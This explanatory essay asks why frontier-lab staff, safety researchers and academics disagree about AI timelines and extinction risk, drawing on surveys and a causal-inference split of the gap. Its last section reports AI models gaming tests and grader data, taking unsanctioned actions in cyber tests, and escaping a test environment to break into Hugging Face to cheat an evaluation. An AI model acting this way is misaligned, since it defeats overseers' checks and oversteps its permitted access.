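# Why frontier-lab staff, AI safety researchers and academics disagree about AI risk: exposure, selection and incentives

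## Who disagrees, about what, and by how much

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon machines will outperform people at most kinds of work, and about how likely such machines are to cause a permanent catastrophe. People who train the largest AI models, and people who work on AI safety, often expect powerful AI sooner and consider it more dangerous than university researchers do. Observers offer three explanations: the work changed these people's minds, people who already held the beliefs took the jobs, or pay, funding and status reward the beliefs. All three assume that this gap exists, but surveys have measured it unevenly. They have reached thousands of researchers who publish papers and a few dozen leaders in AI safety, but have systematically reached almost nobody inside the frontier companies.

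### Four groups with blurred edges

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its capabilities staff make the models more able, for example through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the race between the labs, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

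A safety practitioner is someone whose job is to study or reduce dangers from AI. Some work at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and many work inside the labs. Evan Hubinger, for instance, leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, a team that studies how future systems might misbehave and tests safeguards against it (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). A simple comparison of lab staff with safety practitioners would count him twice.

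Scaling-focused researchers work on, or expect most progress from, larger models, more data and more computing power. They share a view about method and may work anywhere. They seem to be a minority among researchers at large. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, found a related split among about 350 experts. About 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. CFR suggests that one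 camp expects performance to keep rising reliably with size, data and computing power, which keeps frontier AI expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. This explanation is plausible, but CFR inferred the two camps from answers to a question about market concentration.

Academics, who work at universities and research institutes, make up most of the people whom surveys call "AI researchers". In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, they were 77% of respondents. Some academics write papers with lab staff or have lab affiliations themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Anthropic (Jack Clark), as well as the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. The economist Anton Korinek is affiliated with both the University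 of Virginia and Anthropic.

A person's employer doesn't determine their opinion either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has called the risk of an AI takeover overblown and regards centralized control of AI as the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Academics disagree just as widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%, while others called it low and some refused to estimate it, citing a lack of knowledge, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

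### Two quantities

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Forecasters usually give it as a 50% date, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

When people expect AGI to arrive doesn't determine how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects AI to outperform every human within five years may think the result will be safe because engineers will have learned to control it, while someone who expects it only in the next century may think it will probably be fatal. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) polled 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026 and found a correlation of −0.25 between the AGI date and the risk estimate. Those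 who expected AGI sooner tended to see more danger, but differences in timelines accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The link may be stronger in a wider population, because nearly everyone at that meeting expected AGI fairly soon and a narrow range of answers weakens a correlation.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) as their chief worry: 5% did, compared with 1% of the others.

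Wording strongly affects both quantities. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group asks others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the latest round the two answers were 56 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

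### The levels

AI Impacts ran that latest round, the fourth in the series, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues for AI research. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2042, and of every occupation being automated by 2098.

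Respondents were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, which is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, so the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25. The question is broader than many retellings suggest. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the median researcher sees something like a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", but the question also covers outcomes in which humans survive without any power over their future.

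The previous round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace, Richard Korzekwa and colleagues reported a forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. The median risk estimate in the 2023 round was 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, surveys a different group in its three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP): computer scientists, economists, technologists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented the results of the eighth wave in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AI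 counted as AGI only if it beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also for agreement among panelists, who might take years to accept that AI had met this definition. After a critic objected, the institute corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, which had misdescribed another question that asked for predictions of other people's judgments.

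Lab leaders speak of much earlier dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an October 2024 essay that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026, though he added that it might take much longer. Comparing his 2026 with LEAP's 2050 overstates the gap, because 2026 is an earliest plausible date and 2050 is a 50% date. Still, according to Portfolio, the median LEAP expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading labs do.

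Safety practitioners also give early dates. The median leader among the 59 polled in February 2026 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy by 2033, and only a quarter of the 59 chose a year after 2036. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

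The only evidence for frontier-lab staff is individual statements. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He called this his personal view and said the risk from current models was low. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, has put the chance of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Hubinger's number matches the median in the AI Impacts survey, but his claim is far stronger because it covers only literal extinction and only ten years. Hinton, a university researcher, came close to Hubinger's figure when he told the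 BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate".

| Group | Source | 50% date | Median risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Portfolio | 2042, every task | 10%, no time limit |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050, if AGI comes before 2100 | none given |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* | 2033, over 90% of roles | 25%, before 2100 |
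| Frontier-lab staff | no sample | individual statements | individual statements |

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for a probability. They drew authors at random from recent AI papers on a preprint server and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and smaller shares named advanced AI, unspecified safety fears or disempowerment. Together, these last five categories cover at most about 12% of answers, and less if some answers were counted in more than one.

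These results are compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something already happening. The AI Impacts respondents showed the same ordering, with 83% calling the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Experts are fairly optimistic about AI overall. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, against 17% of American adults. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

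### How firm the gap is

Published researchers and safety leaders differ by nine years on timelines and 15 percentage points on risk. Part of the timeline gap comes from differences in the questions and survey dates. Automating 90% of roles is an easier target than beating humans at every task, and the safety leaders answered fourteen months later, after a period of fast progress. Differences in the risk questions could have either widened or narrowed the gap. The safety leaders were asked only about disasters before 2100, which should lower their figure, but their question did not limit the cause to AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The two groups' estimates also overlap, with about a quarter of published researchers giving a risk of at least 25%, the safety leaders' median.

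The safety figures come from people who attended one invitation-only summit on existential risk. One commenter on the results complained that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, and guessed that this cluster covered perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The organiser conceded that an event about existential risk selects for people concerned about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the estimate can depend on the sample. Before the event, an audience at Harvard University gave a median in the 40–60% range on a question adapted from AI Impacts, about ten times the 5% that researchers gave in 2023.

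Critics have raised a similar doubt about AI Impacts' surveys, since worried researchers might be more likely to respond. Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, which makes it hard to attribute the figure to activists. But it is unclear whether people who have barely considered a question can put a meaningful probability on it. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for a probability at all, because the format hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are.

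Grace in turn criticizes the London survey for a response rate of 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. Both numbers fit the same data, since 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the questionnaire (7.6%) and the analysis kept 4,260 (4.3%). Neither project provides much information about the nine in ten who did not reply.

The phrasing of a probability question can distort answers even more. Grace cites a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates came out nearly six orders of magnitude lower. She says nobody seems to have repeated the result and doubts that it would hold widely. If it did, we could learn little about what either group believes from a difference between 10% and 25%.

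In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI only as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and its sample was small, so it cannot replace the 2042 date. It does suggest that the gap between academics and lab staff may have narrowed since December 2024.

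The evidence is weakest for lab staff. Nobody appears to have published a probability sample of them, a survey in which every employee had a known chance of selection. Surveys that report results for "industry" are not a substitute, because the category includes anyone at a company who writes papers. AI Impacts' researchers think that frontier-lab employees are probably under-represented in their data, since those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. Industry researchers as a whole may worry less about AI's risks than academics do. In the London survey, researchers at firms agreed more often than their university colleagues that the public worries too much about these risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Those answers may not reflect the views of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show that working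 close to the technology makes people less worried.

The largest count of lab opinion is a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, signed in July 2026. It asks the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Employees could sign whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and the count leaves out everyone who declined.

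## The three explanations defined and told apart

Researchers on both sides of this disagreement already use all three explanations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could soon take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. A former lab researcher attributed the confidence inside labs to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", which is the exposure explanation. Interviewees at labs mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs. More sceptical interviewees pointed to incentives, saying that labs depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what their models can do.

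The interviews can't show how common each opinion is, because Field and colleagues did not draw a random sample and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviewees were also guessing at causes, and a guess can be true of only some people.

### What each explanation claims

Exposure means that something a person encountered on the job changed their belief, so they would think differently if they had never worked there. The exposure may be to systems, such as using unreleased models and watching internal results improve. The former lab researcher said that people inside labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from those years turned out to be wrong.

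Exposure to arguments needs no special access. Anyone can read a case for why an advanced system might resist being switched off and be persuaded by it, though lab staff may hear it more often. Researchers can also test the effect of arguments directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a Wired article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Because assignment was random, a larger shift among the readers of one passage would be evidence that the passage caused it. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment that randomly assigns people to jobs at frontier labs.

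Exposure to colleagues is harder to isolate. Someone who works among believers may come to agree because they trust their colleagues, or because constant disagreement is tiring, without seeing a new system or hearing a new argument. A lab employee told Field and colleagues that the company's leaders raise worries about AI improving itself and "encourage us to think about them". Such conversations convey both arguments and social approval.

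Selection means that people held the belief first, and it affected whether they joined or stayed in the group. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes psychologist Benjamin Schneider's model, in which organisations attract people similar to those already there, hire people like them, and lose the ones who don't fit. Over time the workforce becomes more alike in personality, values and interests, according to AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*. Schneider used "selection" only for hiring, but here it covers all three stages. Believers may be more likely to apply to a lab (entry), recruiters may prefer applicants who share the company's view (hiring), and doubters may resign sooner (exit, or attrition). Schneider's model concerns personality and values, so applying it to beliefs about AI is an extension.

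AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues for selection at entry, in which people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. In a collection of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. But the collection contained only 13 predictions by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000, and AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers might have known more.

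Incentives reward a belief with money, funding or status. They may change what people say, as when an executive gives investors an earlier date than they privately expect, or an employee keeps quiet about a danger. They may also change what people sincerely believe, because people more easily accept conclusions that make their work valuable. Wishful thinking and self-serving bias, which AI Impacts lists as alternatives to selection, work this way. An anonymous survey can reduce the effect of incentives on stated beliefs but can't remove their effect on sincere ones. Incentives may also change who stays, by making it expensive for some people to leave.

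### Splitting the gap

Economists and statisticians have a standard way to separate the effect of an experience on people from what those people were already like. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, introduces it with an example about hospitals. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had recently spent a night in hospital averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. Most of us would guess that the patients were less healthy to begin with, though hospitals may also make some patients worse.

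To apply the method to AI researchers, let D be 1 for someone who works at a frontier lab and 0 for someone who doesn't. Let Y1 be the risk estimate that a person would give if they worked at the lab, and Y0 the estimate that the same person would give if they had never worked there. Everyone has both values, but we can only ever observe one of them. E[…] means the average, and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Y0 | D=1] is the average estimate that lab staff would have given had they never joined. The observed gap is then:

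E[Y1 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0] = E[Y1 − Y0 | D=1] + (E[Y0 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0])

Subtracting E[Y0 | D=1] and adding it back gives the right-hand side. E[Y1 − Y0 | D=1] is the job's effect on the people who took it. The part in brackets, which economists call selection bias, is how far apart the two groups would have been if nobody had joined a lab.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab staff put the risk of catastrophe at 20% on average and academics at 5%, and that the staff would have said 14% had they never joined a lab. The job then explains 20 − 14 = 6 percentage points of the 15-point gap, or 40%, and selection explains the other 14 − 5 = 9 points, or 60%. A survey of current beliefs provides the 20% and the 5%, but not the 14%, so the accuracy of this split depends on how well we can estimate what the staff would have believed had they not joined.

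The two parts can have opposite signs. If the staff would have said 25% outside the lab, the job lowered their estimate by 5 points and the pre-existing difference is 20 points, which is more than the whole gap. AI Impacts suggests that selection is probably no larger than the differences between groups, but that holds only if nothing in the job pushes beliefs in the opposite direction from selection.

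The job's effect also mixes exposure with incentives. A new employee gains access to unreleased models, believing colleagues, a large salary and a share in the company at about the same time, and the 6 points measure their joint effect. Separating them requires estimating what each would have done alone. Suppose access and colleagues alone would have raised the staff's estimate from 14% to 18%, and pay and status alone from 14% to 15%. Those changes add up to 5 points, but the job added 6. The remaining point comes from the combination, perhaps because people examine evidence less critically when their income depends on accepting it. That point belongs to neither explanation alone, so a claim that "exposure explains two thirds of the job's effect" depends partly on how one assigns it.

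Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they ask how a treatment works. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone and examined how much of the benefit to patients' leg function came through physical activity. The calculation assumes that every way of reaching a given level of activity has the same effect, which the paper calls "at best only approximately satisfied" in that trial. "Exposure" is a much looser quantity than physical activity. Reading an internal report for an hour and training a model for a year are both exposure, and we have no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

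The formula has two more limitations when applied to a workplace. According to *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment*, an effect is stable only if the exposure has the same effect however a person came to receive it, and one person's exposure does not alter its effect on another. Lab jobs violate both conditions, because a pretraining engineer and a policy adviser at the same company have very different jobs, and colleagues influence one another. If a lab hires fifty believers who then persuade a neutral recruit, the selection of the fifty has become exposure for the recruit. For this reason, Llull cautions in *Potential Outcomes and Causality* that the framework is poorly suited to large changes with feedback. It can still describe the effect of one more person joining a lab as it is now.

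Departures complicate the split further. Suppose that ten recruits would all have estimated 14% if they had not joined the lab. The job raises the estimates of five to 26%, and the other five, whose estimates don't change, resign. The job's effect is 12 points among the staff who remain, but it averaged 6 across all ten recruits. A comparison of current staff therefore can't tell us what a lab does to a typical new employee.

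| Route | What happens | Where it enters the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to systems | Unreleased models or internal results change a person's mind | Job's effect |
| Exposure to arguments or colleagues | Reasoning, trust or group pressure changes a person's mind | Job's effect, or pre-existing difference if it came before the job |
| Selection at entry or hiring | Believers apply more often, or recruiters prefer them | Pre-existing difference |
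| Selection at exit | Doubters leave sooner | Pre-existing difference if they already doubted; job's effect if the job failed to persuade them |
| Incentive on what people say | Staff state a belief they don't fully hold | Job's effect, if the data record stated beliefs |
| Incentive on sincere belief | Rewards make a conclusion easier to accept | Job's effect |
| Incentive on who stays | Pay keeps some people and not others | Same as selection at exit |

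### Three hard cases

Suppose a researcher who is undecided about AI risk joins a lab to get access to its models, and six months of experiments convince her that the risk is high. The job changed her belief, so this is exposure, even though she chose the job because she expected to learn from it. Her choice still affects how far her case generalises. *Potential Outcomes and Randomization*, another textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those who would benefit. Ventilation adds an average of 4.4 years for the patients who receive it and would take an average of 3.2 years from the other patients. Similarly, the people who join labs may be those whom the experience affects most.

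*Unconfoundedness*, a chapter of the same book, gives a version of the formula that allows for this. It splits the gap into the job's average effect on everyone, the pre-existing difference, and an adjustment, which is the share of people outside labs multiplied by how much more the job affects staff than it would affect outsiders. In the invented example, suppose labs employ a tenth of all researchers and a lab job would raise an academic's estimate by only 1 point. The average effect on everyone is then 1.5 points, the pre-existing difference is still 9, and the adjustment is 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 4.5. The total is 15 again. The job changes the estimates of the people who took it a good deal, but sending every professor to a lab for a year would change the field's average opinion very little.

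A mentor might persuade a student that AI is dangerous and then recommend him to a lab, which hires him partly because of his views. Relative to the job this is selection, because he would have held the belief even if the lab had rejected him. But he holds it because of arguments and a trusted colleague, so if D records meeting the mentor instead of taking the job, the same belief counts as exposure. Both descriptions are correct, because one concerns the job and the other concerns the mentor. Calling the belief selection means only that it came before the job, and it could still have come from evidence, temperament or a persuasive friend. The case is harder to classify if the lab pays for the mentor's programme, since the mentoring is then arguably part of working there.

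The third case is an employee who has believed for a decade that AI will transform the world and who stays at a lab because her shares may become very valuable. Her pay didn't create her belief. But it can change the average belief among staff, because a colleague who doubts that AI will be so important should also expect the shares to be worth less, and so has less reason to stay. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) tested three reasons for giving middle managers stock options: motivating them, attracting particular kinds of employee, and keeping them. It rejected motivation as an explanation of company-wide plans and found the other two consistent with the data. The study did not measure beliefs about technology, but its findings make it plausible that equity affects opinion within a company mainly by influencing who joins and who stays. The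 employee's shares might also make her slower to notice evidence against her view. That would be an incentive acting on a sincere belief, and she probably couldn't tell it was happening.

### Academics also have jobs

The formula uses people outside labs (D=0) as the baseline, but their beliefs need explaining too. Most of them work at universities, which also choose whom to hire, surround them with like-minded colleagues and reward some opinions more than others. Y0 is therefore mostly the belief that a person would hold as an academic. Suppose lab staff would say 17% in some neutral setting, 20% in the lab and 14% in a university. The lab then raises their estimate by 3 points and the university lowers it by 3. The job's effect in the formula is the full 6-point difference, however much of it comes from each.

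Some interviewees described pressures of this kind. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly designing ever better AI) risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab employee thought that raising the subject at a university could cost people their funding, but this is an outsider's impression, and Field and colleagues offer no data on grants. Academics may also have good reasons for doubt, because they have watched decades of confident promises about AI fail, which is also a form of exposure, though to a different record from the one lab staff see.

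Academics differ from lab staff in what they have read as well as what they have used. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as keeping themselves running. Unfamiliarity could explain why academics worry less, but people who find the subject unconvincing may also read less about it.

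Selection can also change the average view at universities, because labs hire some academics away. Suppose that 20 of 100 academics put the risk at 30% and the other 80 put it at 5%, for an average of 10%. If a lab hires the 20, the lab's average is 30% and the university's falls to 5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that found these two averages might lead each group to look for something that had changed the other's views.

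### Timelines and risk estimates

The same explanation need not account for disagreement about both timelines and risk. Daily work with a lab's newest model gives staff fairly direct evidence about the speed of progress, because they can compare it with last year's model and see what it now does unaided. It gives them weaker evidence about whether a far more capable successor would stay under human control. Tests in which current models misbehave can inform a risk estimate, but only with an argument for why the results would apply to future systems. We should therefore expect exposure to systems to affect timelines more than risk estimates, and exposure to arguments to matter relatively more for risk.

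Selection and incentives may also affect timelines and risk estimates differently. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has a reason to join a lab whether they consider it wonderful or dangerous, as an engineer in the first case and perhaps as a safety researcher in the second. Selection could therefore change a lab's average timeline a lot but its average risk estimate very little. Investors reward a company for saying that powerful AI is near. They have less obvious reason to reward it for saying that its product may kill everyone, although that claim also advertises the product's power. A safety organisation needs donors to believe the risk is substantial, but it can raise money without a short timeline if it persuades them that preparation takes decades.

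The available comparisons are small or crude. Field asked participants to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry respondents agreed slightly less than academics that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18), and slightly more that people overstate the catastrophic risks (3.57 against 3.27). This would fit industry respondents expecting AGI sooner but worrying less about it, but they made up only about a sixth of the sample, and differences of about 0.3 among so few people could easily be chance. Safety researchers disagreed strongly with both statements, averaging 1.86 and 1.57, but there were fewer than a dozen of them, and most came from a single fellowship.

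The much larger 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same median risk estimate, 5%, in industry and academia, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)*. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question. Thinking about it may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. "Industry" covers far more than frontier labs, so the equal medians show only that working for a company isn't by itself associated with greater worry.

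The formula uses averages, but surveys usually report medians, so both quantities need some care. We can split a difference between medians in the same way, but the part due to the job would no longer be the typical person's change of mind. Timelines have a further problem, because anyone who answers "never" gives no date to average. A researcher who wanted to split the timeline gap would do better to ask for the probability of AGI by a fixed year.

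## What lab staff see that others do not

If exposure explains part of the gap, frontier-lab staff must learn something at work that other researchers learn later or never. Staff use unreleased models, watch results change as models grow, see attempts fail, hand their own tasks to AI and catch models misbehaving in tests. Some of these experiences would make a person expect powerful AI sooner or fear it more, and others would do the opposite.

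### What the work can teach

Staff use the newest models first, and the public may wait a long time for some of them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it could find exploitable flaws in nearly all major software. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic's staff were relying heavily on another model, "Model 2", for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

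Staff also use far more AI than most people. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that one research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours, about ten times what a subscriber could get from a $200 monthly plan in that time. These are rough figures from a personal newsletter. He prices the run at about $1,250, so a professor with a small grant could buy as much output from a released model.

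Training curves are harder for an outsider to obtain. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If a text has N tokens x₁ to x_N, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. If the loss L is calculated with natural logarithms, e^L is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among. Loss tends to fall smoothly as models and datasets grow, so engineers can train several small models and extrapolate from their losses to estimate the loss of a large model before training it.

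In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published part of the company's pretraining loss curve on 22 November 2026. Labs usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On a held-out sample of company code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7), GPT-4 about 0.91 (about 2.5) and a later model 0.76 (about 2.1). OpenAI also said that its curve had accelerated steeply in 2026, which its pretraining staff could have seen as it happened.

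The curve predicts loss much better than it predicts abilities. GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and models with a loss below 0.8 became far better at mathematics and cybersecurity, but Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, doesn't know what they will be, and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. So an engineer at OpenAI can be confident that the next model will predict text better without knowing what else it will do.

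Seeing failures should make lab staff more cautious than outsiders about predicting AI progress. The public sees the models that companies release, while staff also see runs that went wrong and expensive models that barely beat their predecessors. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and conceded in its report that Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos. Labs rarely describe what they abandon, so outsiders can't tell how many disappointing results they haven't seen.

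Staff have also watched AI take over parts of their own jobs. By November 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) takes these figures from the companies' own reports. A professor can use similar tools, but probably hasn't watched a large research organisation hand over most of its programming to AI.

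People who delegate this much also see many mistakes. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a user who caught four factual errors in one tutorial the model had written. In another case, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code in an attempt to get a favorable measurement by chance.

Lab staff can learn about a model's misbehaviour before the public does. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make a program run faster, and it moved the computation outside the timed section. In another, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. But few employees see such behaviour first-hand. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. So most staff, like academics,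 read someone else's summary, though they may get it sooner and in more detail. Some outsiders also see misbehaviour directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

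### Researchers who changed their minds

The best evidence that seeing new systems changes beliefs comes from outside the labs. AI Impacts surveyed researchers between June and August 2022 and again in October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast in 2022 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. The 13-year shift is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001 among respondents who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities).

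A change in who answered probably doesn't explain it either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the four new ones held similar opinions to the rest. However, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. This could mean that researchers were influenced by a general mood without reconsidering the details. But they already expected AI to do most of these tasks soon. If they had cut every waiting time by a third, a date 37 years away would have moved about 12 years earlier, and one seven years away only about two.

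Besides ChatGPT, researchers in those months saw many people sign two open letters warning about AI and governments begin to discuss regulating it. The surveys didn't follow individuals, so we can't check whether the heaviest users of the new systems changed their minds most. The shift is good evidence that researchers respond to systems they can try, which makes it plausible that lab staff respond to internal ones. But because anyone could use ChatGPT, the shift provides no evidence about private exposure itself.

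The closest thing to a natural experiment for lab staff came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed break-outs by its own models at about the same time, and Fortune (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations. Citing nine people, The New York Times reported, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Many of those employees agreed that companies were building AI too fast. Coxon, who resigned in September, said that such incidents had increased his concern. Anthropic cited the incidents in August when it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

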